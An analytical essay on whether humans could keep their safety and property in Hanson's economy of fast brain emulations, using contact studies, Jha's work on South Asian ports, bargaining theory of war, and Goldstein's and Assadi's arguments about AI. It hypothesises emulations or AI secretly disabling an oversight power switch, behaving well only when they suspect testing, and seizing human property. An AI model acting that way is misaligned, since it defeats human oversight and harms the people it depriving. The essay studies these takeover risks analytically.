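Humans would find it hard to punish other humans who harm emulations quickly enough to satisfy the emulations. If a human sabotaged a cooling plant and the police took three days to arrest him, emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would wait about eight subjective years for the arrest. Many emulations would conclude that humans don't punish their own. Emulated police could work faster, but humans would then depend on emulations to judge them.

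Fear of escalation would work even less well. It restrains people only if they expect to lose from a wider fight, and emulations who outnumbered humans and ran the power stations might expect to lose little. A quarrel could also escalate for what felt to emulations like a decade in under four calendar days, before human leaders had agreed on how to respond. This fear would protect humans best at the start, when they could still switch off the emulations' computers.

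### Friendship across a gap in speed

Hanson also relies on personal ties. A psychological theory about such ties, the contact hypothesis, holds that contact with members of another group reduces prejudice if the two sides cooperate, meet as equals, share a goal and have the approval of their communities' leaders. Good evidence supports this in peaceful settings. But Mousa, in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (2020), notes that only a handful of contact studies involve groups in conflict, citing reviews by Pettigrew and Tropp (2006) and by Paluck, Green and Green (2019). Contact also reduces ethnic prejudice less than it reduces prejudice against groups such as elderly or disabled people.

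Mousa tested the idea in a hard setting. In 2014 the Islamic State (ISIS) drove about 100,000 Christians into Iraqi Kurdistan, and many of them believed their Muslim neighbours had helped ISIS. Mousa recruited 42 Christian amateur football teams in two cities and gave each team three extra players for a two-month league, randomly assigning teams to receive either Muslims or Christians.

Christians who had Muslim teammates in a football league were 26 percentage points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize and 13 points more willing to join a mixed team the next season. Six months after the league ended, they were 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims.

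Playing on a mixed team did not detectably change how players behaved away from football. Mousa gave every player an $8 voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city a 40-minute drive away, and invited them all to a mixed dinner. Players from mixed teams were no more likely to use the voucher or attend the dinner. They were also no more comfortable with having Muslim neighbours, although they did become more likely to call Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions arbitrary.

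The design favoured a good result, since Muslims made up only a quarter of each mixed team and had also fled ISIS. Humans and emulations might extend goodwill to strangers more easily because they wouldn't have just come out of a war. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to expect too much from mixed workplaces, since an emulation might like the three humans on its team and still vote to take property from all other humans.

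Hanson's argument requires only enough friendships between humans and emulations for humans to hear of a plot in time, not general goodwill. But emulations' speed would make even those friendships hard to form. The table shows how ordinary contact would feel to emulations at several speeds, including 260 times human speed, as in Hanson's 1994 example.

| Emulation's speed | A one-hour conversation | A reply the next day | A two-month football league |
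|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times human | 10 hours | 10 days | 20 months |
| 100 times | 4 days | 3 months | 17 years |
| 260 times | 11 days | 8½ months | 43 years |
| 1,000 times | 6 weeks | 2 years 9 months | 167 years |

An emulation running at ten times human speed could easily keep up a friendship with a human by letter. At 1,000 times, a reply sent within the hour would take up to about six weeks of the emulation's time, much like writing to someone across the Atlantic in the days of sail. People kept up friendships and businesses that way, but usually with someone they had already met.

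Meeting in person would be harder. Hanson notes that small, fast bodies would need higher-pitched sound. If an emulation spoke 260 times faster than a human, its voice would be about eight octaves higher, well above the range of human hearing. To an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, a human who crossed a room in five seconds would seem to take 83 minutes. Emulations might see humans every day without ever speaking to them, and Mousa cites several studies in which that kind of exposure, without conversation, increased prejudice.

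An emulation could slow down to talk with a human, and running at human speed for an hour would cost very little. But its fast friends would live through six weeks in that hour, and its job would have changed by the time it returned. It could send a slow copy instead, but then only the copy would befriend the human, at least until somebody learned to merge two minds.

Humans also wouldn't have enough time to spend with all the emulations. Suppose there are eight billion humans and 100 billion emulations running at 1,000 times human speed, and each emulation wants one hour with a human per subjective year. Each emulation would need 1,000 hours per calendar year. With 12.5 emulations for every human, each human would have to supply 12,500 hours a year, but a year has fewer than 8,800 hours.

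The first emulations would start with human friends and families, but copying would make those ties hard to maintain. A sister could stay close to a few copies of her brother, but not to 33 million. After a few centuries of subjective time, emulations would also have a long history in which humans had taken no part. Hanson expects fast emulations to write the history of the era. Caplan's forecast of a separate identity seems right for most fast emulations, but that identity wouldn't necessarily lead to hatred.

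### When trade protects a minority

Trade can give people a reason to protect strangers they don't much like, but mobs and governments have repeatedly attacked trading minorities such as the Chinese in Indonesia, South Asians in East Africa and Jews in Europe. The economist Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, used the old ports of South Asia to test when trade has this protective effect.

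From about the 8th century to the 17th, Muslims dominated trade across the Indian Ocean, because the world's largest textile market took place during the pilgrimage to Mecca. Hindus in the ports couldn't easily build a rival network or seize the existing one. Any Muslim could join the trade fairly cheaply, so competition among Muslim merchants kept prices down and gave their Hindu neighbours a share of the gains.

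Jha compared 59 towns that had been medieval ports with other towns in the region. Between 1850 and 1950, long after Europeans had broken Muslim dominance of the sea routes, about 10 percent of the old ports had a Hindu-Muslim riot, compared with about 40 percent of the other towns. After allowing for geography, the old ports had about one-fifth as many riots as similar towns, even though they were poorer and more mixed, conditions that researchers usually associate with more violence.

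Jha checked whether something else about ports might explain the difference. Towns that were overseas ports in 1907 were no more peaceful than other towns, so simply being a port was probably not the cause. Thirteen medieval ports had silted up and lost their shipping, yet they remained about as peaceful as the other medieval ports. Traders might have chosen towns that were already tolerant, so Jha also used natural harbours to predict where ports would arise. These estimates also associate medieval ports with less violence, but many are imprecise.

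Other kinds of wealth and contact didn't have the same effect. Towns where Mughal emperors had set up mints had about twice as many riots as similar towns, probably because Hindus and Muslims there had competed for the same patrons. Surat, an old port, and Ahmadabad, a former capital less than 140 miles away, have similar shares of Muslims. In the 2002 Gujarat riots, Ahmadabad had 24 days of rioting and more than 324 deaths. A newspaper editorial later called Surat an "oasis of peace".

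According to Jha, peace lasts when both groups share the gains from trade and each supplies something the other lacks and can't copy cheaply or take by force. *What prevents Hindu-Muslim conflict*, a blog post about a podcast interview with Jha, adds that the weaker group should be able to leave or stop producing. Humans in Hanson's economy would meet few of these conditions.

| What protected Muslim traders | Position of biological humans in Hanson's economy |
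|---|---|
| They supplied shipping that Hindus lacked | They supply land and capital, but almost no work |
| Hindus couldn't copy their network | Emulations can copy almost any skill |
| Nobody could seize the network | A government can seize land and shares |
| Competing merchants shared the gains | The gains spread only if many humans own property and compete |
| Traders could move elsewhere | Land can't move, and emulations can leave far more easily than humans |

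Jha names wealth, machines and land as assets that fail to keep the peace in the long run because a stronger group can take them, and these are the assets humans would be living on. In the early years, humans and emulations might also compete for the same jobs, which would make the humans' position more like Ahmadabad's than Surat's.

If Hanson is wrong about the economy and some essential work remains that only humans can do, humans would be better protected, because emulations would need them as Hindu merchants needed Muslim shipping. A slower and less complete economic change would therefore make humans less rich in total but probably safer.

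Human owners could also share more of their gains. Muslim merchants shared theirs by paying taxes on trade, starting joint ventures with Hindus, and endowing water projects and even Hindu temples. The Bohras, a Muslim trading community based in Surat, funded clinics for their non-Bohra neighbours. Human landlords could similarly pay for backups or retirement for emulations who couldn't afford them. If a few families owned all the land under the emulation cities, high rents would give tenants a much stronger motive to seize it.

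Jha's most encouraging finding for Hanson is that tolerance outlasted its cause. Muslims lost control of the sea routes by about 1700, but between 1950 and 1995 the old ports still had less than half as many riots as similar towns. Customs and organisations built up during the trade had kept working. Humans who were no longer useful might likewise benefit from habits that formed when emulations still needed them.

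But the ports had close to a thousand years to form those habits, while humans and emulations might have only a few years of working together. The habits would then have to last through far more subjective time, because emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would experience three centuries, the time from 1700 to the end of Jha's data, in less than four calendar months. Even among the old ports, most had at least one riot between 1850 and 1995, a span those emulations would experience in 53 days. Trade seems to have made violence rarer without ruling it out, though a riot is much less severe than the destruction of a minority.

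### Wealth on one side, numbers on the other

In Hanson's scenario, humans would own most of the wealth while emulations would make up most of the population. Researchers long disagreed about whether inequality causes civil war, partly because they measured inequality between individuals. Cederman and colleagues measured it between ethnic groups. They combined maps of where each group lived with a grid of local economic output in 1990 to estimate each group's output per person, then compared that with the country's average.

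Groups much richer or poorer than average were more likely to fight. In a version of the model limited to groups of at least 500,000 people, a group half as rich or twice as rich as the average had about three times the odds of entering a civil war in a given year as a group at the average. Exclusion from national government multiplied the odds by about 3.3. The researchers suggested that poor groups fight because they resent being left behind and rich groups because they resent subsidising the rest, but had no direct evidence of these feelings.

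Both emulations and humans would be at risk of conflict in Hanson's economy. Emulations would be poor, and they would be excluded from power if humans denied them the vote. If emulations gained the vote, humans would become a rich group without power. In the model, a group that is twice as rich as average and shut out of government has about ten times the odds of war of a group with average wealth and a share in government.

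The gap between humans and emulations would be far larger than any the researchers studied. If every human earned the $12,000 a year and every emulation the $1.10 from the earlier example, a society of eight billion humans and 100 billion emulations would have an average income of about $890. Humans would have more than 13 times the average and emulations about 1/800 of it. In the main analysis, the richest group was 3.3 times richer than average and the poorest was six times poorer, so the model can't give a sensible probability for this case. Emulations might also be less bothered by the gap than these figures imply, since $1.10 would cover their needs.

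A group's relative size also mattered, though this result was weaker. The risk was highest when a group made up a little over a third of the combined population of that group and the groups in power. Very small groups couldn't win, and large ones could often get concessions without fighting. If the number of emulations doubled every month, they would pass through the dangerous range, from 10 to 60 percent of the population, in under four months. Emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would experience those months as about three centuries.

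Later work partly supports the link between group inequality and war. The follow-up article *Triangulating horizontal inequality* combines the output grid with satellite images of lights at night and survey data to correct the weaknesses of each, and still calls the link "controversial". The Asia Foundation's *Inequality and Identity-Based Conflict* (2020), a review of the research, concludes with certainty only that economic and political inequality between ethnic groups at the national level makes civil war more likely. It found no evidence of an effect for some other kinds of inequality and conflict.

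Two features of the original study limit how well it applies to emulations. The method works only for groups with their own territory, and Cederman and colleagues say it can't measure the gap between Hutu and Tutsi in Rwanda, who lived intermingled. It therefore fits emulations living in their own cities better than emulations in the integrated society that Hanson recommends. The researchers also left out groups that dominated the government, because a group can't rebel against a government it controls. Emulations might come to dominate a government, and they could then take human property by changing the law, without starting a civil war.

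### What early emulations could show

Human history gives Hanson good reason to expect peace at first, when emulations would be few, run near human speed and depend on people. It supports peace much less later, because most fast emulations would have no human friends, and humans would have little to sell that others couldn't copy or take. Policing within clans is the most promising of the protections that might last, but it works only if clans want to keep the peace with humans.

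Researchers could learn more from early emulations than from any group of people, because they could assign copies of the same person to different conditions. In Mousa's experiment, the mixed and all-Christian teams were made up of different men. With emulations, fifty copies could work in teams with humans while fifty others worked only among themselves. Researchers could then give all of them a chance to profit at the expense of humans they had never met. If the copies with human colleagues protected strangers, not just their colleagues, that would support Hanson's case more strongly than the football results do.

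Caplan's prediction would be quick to test. A community of emulations running at 1,000 times human speed could live apart from humans for fifty subjective years in 18 days. If its members had become indifferent or hostile to humans by then, governments would know to keep emulations slow or have them live among humans. Testing whether emulations and humans become friends would take longer, because the human participants would live through the experiment at normal speed.

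However, emulations might guess that they were being tested, and those who depended on humans for electricity would have a strong reason to behave well. Evidence from ordinary life would be harder to fake. Courts could record whether clans handed over members who had cheated humans, especially when nobody could have forced them to. Economists could check whether emulations broke more contracts with humans in industries that no longer needed human workers than in industries that still did. If so, humans would have a warning while they still held most of the jobs and votes.

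## Could people who no longer work keep their property?

Many people already live off property they own without working. Caplan asks at Econlib whether anyone should feel bad for General Motors' majority shareholders because they don't assemble cars. But those shareholders can rely on courts and police that the car workers don't control. In the emulation economy Hanson describes, biological humans would start out owning nearly everything, while emulations would do the work and could soon win most fights. Unless sympathy or habit held emulations back, humans would keep their property only if emulations stood to lose more than they gained by taking it.

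### Why a deal usually exists

The bargaining theory of war gives a way to make that comparison. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the puzzle of why wars happen when fighting destroys things and both sides would do better to agree on a division beforehand. Suppose two people are dividing $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so fighting is worth $30 to each on average. Any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

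In general, suppose side A would win with probability p, and a war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B, measured as fractions of the prize. Both sides then prefer peace if A's share is between

p − c_A and p + c_B

There is always some division of property that both sides prefer to fighting, as long as fighting causes losses and neither side likes risk for its own sake. But one side may prefer fighting to today's division.

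Suppose total wealth is 100 and humans own 90. Emulations would win a conflict with probability 0.95, at a cost to them of 10. On average, fighting gives them

0.95 × 100 − 10 = 85

while peace leaves them with the 10 they already own. Humans must therefore hand over at least 75 or be attacked. They may have to hand over more, because their own chance of winning is only one in twenty. Fighting is worth at most 5 to them, before counting the damage they would suffer, so emulations who bargained hard could leave them with almost nothing.

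The original division is safe only if seizing human property would cost emulations more than 85. If humans owned 5, emulations would already have 95, which is as much as they could expect from a war that cost them nothing. Any cost would then deter them.

The table applies this to an earlier example, in which the economy doubles every month and human wealth grows at nine-tenths of that rate. Shares and costs are percentages of all wealth at the time.

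| Time since the start | Humans' share | Seizure must cost emulations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | more than 85 |
| One year | 39 | more than 34 |
| Two years | 17 | more than 12 |
| Three and a half years | 5 | anything at all |

A shrinking share may therefore be safer than a large one, and it needn't make humans poorer. In this example, they would own about 1,800 times as much after one year as they did at the start. Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, makes a similar prediction about AI in an interview (Filan 2026, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*). He expects that AI systems will come to own most property by investing their wages, and will then have no reason to fight humans for the rest.

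This protection fails if the cost of seizing human property falls faster than the human share does. If emulations were certain to win at a cost of 1, humans would be safe only with a share of 1 or less, and emulations would gain far more than they lost by taking the 17 that humans held after two years. The calculation also treats emulations as a single owner. An emulation with no savings has more to gain from a seizure than one with a large fortune to lose, so humans would be safer if many emulations owned property than if a few clans owned it all.

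Even in peace, humans may not keep what they have. Assadi tells Filan that Thomas Jefferson planned to teach Native Americans modern farming so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land. The United States would then acquire the rest through what Assadi calls a "semi-coerced sale". Assadi considers the plan economically rational, though not necessarily just. Humans who gave up 75 of their 90 would accept a similar bargain. A legislature controlled by emulations might impose it through a steep land tax, without anyone being attacked.

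### Why the deal might fail

Hidden information can lead rational opponents to fight even though both would prefer a deal. Suppose humans believe that emulations have only an even chance of winning, because humans control a switch that cuts the power to the data centres. Humans calculate that fighting is worth 40 to emulations, so they offer 30 on top of the 10 that emulations already own. But emulations have secretly disabled the switch and know that fighting is worth 85 to them, so they attack.

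The emulations could try to avoid this war by revealing what they had done, but humans would then repair the switch. Fearon describes a similar problem before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders underestimated Japan's army and refused to compromise. Japan had no reason to expect Russia to believe its boasts, and explaining how it planned to win might have ruined the plan.

Two sides may also fight because the prize can't be divided, as when two princes claim one throne. Fearon finds this less convincing, since the sides could usually pay each other or take turns. Powell (2006) argues that such disputes are commitment problems, in which both sides would gain from a deal but one can't credibly promise to keep it. Money and shares are easy to divide, but control of the courts or the electricity supply is harder to bargain over, because whoever gets it can then demand more.

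Fast growth in one side's power creates a commitment problem of its own. Suppose emulations would have a 30 percent chance of winning a war today but a 95 percent chance next year, and a war would cost each side 10. If humans attack now, they can expect

0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60

If humans wait, emulations will be able to insist that humans keep no more than 15. Both sides would do better if emulations promised to leave humans 70 for good. Emulations would get 30, which is more than the 20 they could expect from a war today. But nobody could hold emulations to that promise a year later. Humans might therefore attack even if they never expected emulations to attack them, because the declining side, in Fearon's words, "fears the peace it will have to accept".

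But the growth from emulations gives human owners a reason to wait. If the economy grew 4,096-fold in that year, 15 percent of it would be worth about a thousand times as much as the 60 they could win by fighting now. If it doubled only every 18 months, 15 percent would be worth 24, and attacking would look better. So the danger may be greatest if the emulations' military power grows much faster than everyone's income. In either case, people who had lived on wages and owned nothing would gain little from waiting, and a high average return would not comfort someone who feared being killed.

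### War with AI and war with emulations

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, who co-wrote the argument for peace through trade, applies Fearon's theory to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He considers AI systems that have roughly human-level power, can reason strategically and have goals that conflict with people's, but he does not discuss emulations. He thinks there is a significant chance of war even if both sides act rationally, because each may misjudge the other's strength and because the balance of power may shift quickly.

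Goldstein also expects a war to be hard to limit. Human enemies often stop at focal points, obvious limits that each side expects the other to respect, such as a coastline or the taboo on nuclear weapons. These limits work best when both sides have similar things to lose. An army may spare enemy cities to protect its own. AI may have no cities or civilians, so humans would have nothing comparable to spare in return.

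Some of these causes would be weaker if the other side had human minds.

| Cause of war in Goldstein's analysis | Would human-like minds weaken it? |
|---|---|
| The two sides draw different conclusions from the same evidence | Yes, at first: emulations would begin with human habits of judgment |
| Humans can't tell how the other side will pursue its goals | Partly: human motives are familiar, but they could drift |
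| Humans assume the other side is too docile to fight | Partly: people know that people rebel, but may see emulations as tools |
| The two sides have never fought before | No |
| One side's power grows fast or in sudden jumps | No |
| The two sides share no limits on fighting | Partly: emulations would know the laws of war and have cities, but backups would make their losses less final |

Emulations' likeness to humans would not remove the most serious cause of conflict, a shift in power, because they could still grow stronger by adding hardware, copying themselves and running faster. Goldstein, citing later work by Fearon, notes that rational opponents may be able to keep bargaining through a gradual shift in power, but that sudden shifts are more dangerous. He proposes capping improvements in AI capabilities. Emulations might also benefit from a similar limit on their number or speed, because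 Fearon shows that a rising power can gain by giving up some of its new strength if this persuades a frightened rival not to attack.

Few historical cases test how well such limits would work. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid shifts in economic power "exceedingly rare", but such shifts would happen all the time in an economy that doubled every month.

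### Would robbing humans frighten everyone else?

In the numerical example, seizure costs 10, but the cost could be much higher if Hanson is right that robbing humans would endanger emulations' own property. Assadi makes a similar argument in *The case for AI property rights* about AI systems that can earn wages and own things. Unlike Salib and Goldstein, Assadi doesn't assume that humans will have any labour to sell.

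Assadi's example is Alaska, whose private and state property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. He thinks they hold back mainly because everyone else would then wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing.

Assadi supports this with War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921, under which the government nationalised industry without compensation and seized food from peasants. According to the figures Assadi gives Filan, industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the policy can't account for the whole collapse. The Bolsheviks also took property from people who were producing things. Human rentiers would produce almost nothing, so robbing them would not discourage any working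 emulation who trusted that only rentiers would be robbed.

Filan makes much the same objection, arguing that owners who do no useful work are an obvious group to single out. Assadi replies that today's workers will be obsolete one day too, which is similar to Hanson's reply about ageing emulations.

Assadi adds that even the strongest AI systems, which might never become obsolete, would suffer if weaker ones went on strike or demanded higher pay. Filan points out that the strongest could kill the weaker ones and run more copies of themselves on the captured computers. Emulations could also copy themselves instantly onto captured hardware, an advantage that human conquerors of land don't have. Assadi answers that computers are easier to wreck than land, so the intended victims could threaten to destroy their own.

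A stronger objection is that the powerful could protect one another's property but not that of humans. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, compares this to a farmer taking eggs from a hen, which doesn't make a neighbour think the farmer is a thief. It also predicts that if a city's laws gave mice most of the property and the right to make all the big decisions, its human residents would soon hold nearly all the real power. It adds that AI systems might inspect one another's minds, so they wouldn't need to judge each other's honesty by how they treated humans.

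These comparisons fit emulations less well than AI. Hens have never owned property, whereas the first emulations would remember owning homes and savings under the same law as everyone else. Emulated brains would also be hard to interpret, so emulations would still have to judge strangers by their conduct. But legislators could recognize biological humans as people and still pass a statute that excludes them from property protections.

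In the bargaining example, if humans own 90 and fighting costs emulations 10, panic over a seizure would have to destroy about 79 percent of all wealth to deter an attack, a collapse on the scale of War Communism. If humans own 30, a loss of about 16 percent is enough. Assadi's argument is therefore much more convincing once emulations own a substantial share of the wealth.

It also depends on nobody starting to seize property. Filan suggests that each AI might have a 0.5 percent chance of trying, and that the first success would give the others less reason to hold back. Assadi finds this "somewhat concerning" but thinks the AIs might police each other. He puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement by AI at roughly 5 to 10 percent if people follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These are guesses, and much of the risk comes from the possibility that a single AI becomes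 powerful enough to need nobody else. A group of loyal copies of one person would raise the same problem if it became that powerful.

### Landlords, princes and pensioners

Japan's landlords are a good test, because the government took most of their wealth by law and in peacetime. The Allied occupation ordered a land reform in 1946. According to *Japan's post-war agricultural land reform*, by the country's agriculture ministry, the government bought all the tenanted land of absentee owners. Landlords who lived locally could keep about one hectare of tenanted land and about three hectares in all. The government bought 1.74 million hectares in total.

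The Japanese government paid for the land, but at prices based on a formula fixed in autumn 1945, just before severe inflation. *The Japanese Land Reform* reports that the official price of 150 kilograms of rice rose from 150 yen to 4,600 yen. A landlord whose field had been worth 100 such loads of rice would eventually have received enough to buy about three. He would have lost nearly all the field's value even though the law recognised his ownership and compensated him.

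Reformers elsewhere justified such measures by what landlords did or failed to do. *Significance of Land Reform* quotes a 1951 United Nations report on poor countries, which condemned "a landlord class which performs no useful social function". An emulation running for office could say the same of the humans who owned the land under its city.

Scholars disagree about the economic effects of the Japanese reform. Kitamura, in *Tillers of Prosperity*, finds that it led farmers to use more machinery and raised farm incomes. Kawagoe (1999), in *Agricultural land reform in postwar Japan*, thinks farming grew for other reasons, possibly including better technical knowledge and a renewed supply of fertiliser. *The Fable of Land Reform*, by contrast, argues that local investors had used leases to lend to farmers, and that banning leases slowed productivity growth. Even slower growth is far from the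 collapse that Assadi's argument implies.

The reform may have been meant to make property safer. *A Taste of Communists' Own Medicine* (Chiang, Fan and Hsu, 2025) describes the reforms in Japan and Taiwan as a strategy to stop communism from spreading. A government that takes land from an unpopular few to prevent a revolution may reassure other owners. If emulations with savings feared a revolt by their poorer neighbours, they might support a similar measure against human landlords.

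Assadi cites Indian royal houses that kept their lands under British rule as evidence that conquerors seldom take everything, but the princes later lost income they had been promised. After independence, they gave up their states, and the new constitution guaranteed them tax-free payments. Some later joined an opposition party that defeated several government candidates in the 1967 election. In 1970 a bill to end the payments passed the lower house of parliament but failed in the upper one. The president then withdrew recognition from all the princes, but the Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional. In 1971 parliament amended the constitution to end the payments.

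Princely families told the Supreme Court of India (1993) that the guarantees were part of the constitution's basic structure because they had helped to unite the country, but the court upheld the amendment. The princes had traded power for a promise that they couldn't enforce without that power, and humans would face the same commitment problem. The constitution protected the payments for about 21 years, and the amendment didn't confiscate the princes' palaces or other private property. But emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 21 years in less than eight days.

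People may also seize property even when doing so harms them. The Cherokees had treaties with the United States and had taken up modern farming when Andrew Jackson's administration stripped them of their land and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even in selfish terms, because it gave other tribes less reason to trust American offers, which made later wars worse. But the settlers who wanted the land didn't suffer most of that harm, and the prospect of it didn't stop them. Fear of weakening property rights in general protects a minority only if the people in power expect to suffer from the damage themselves.

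Pensioners have been safer than any of these groups. They can vote, and most workers hope to retire one day, whereas few Indian voters expected to become princes. Pensioners also hold much of their wealth in the same funds as workers, so a government can't easily ruin those funds without hurting workers too. Humans could get similar protection by investing in the same funds as emulations, instead of directly owning the land under emulation cities. Legislators could still tax only the biological shareholders, but they would have to single them out explicitly in a law that every other investor could read.
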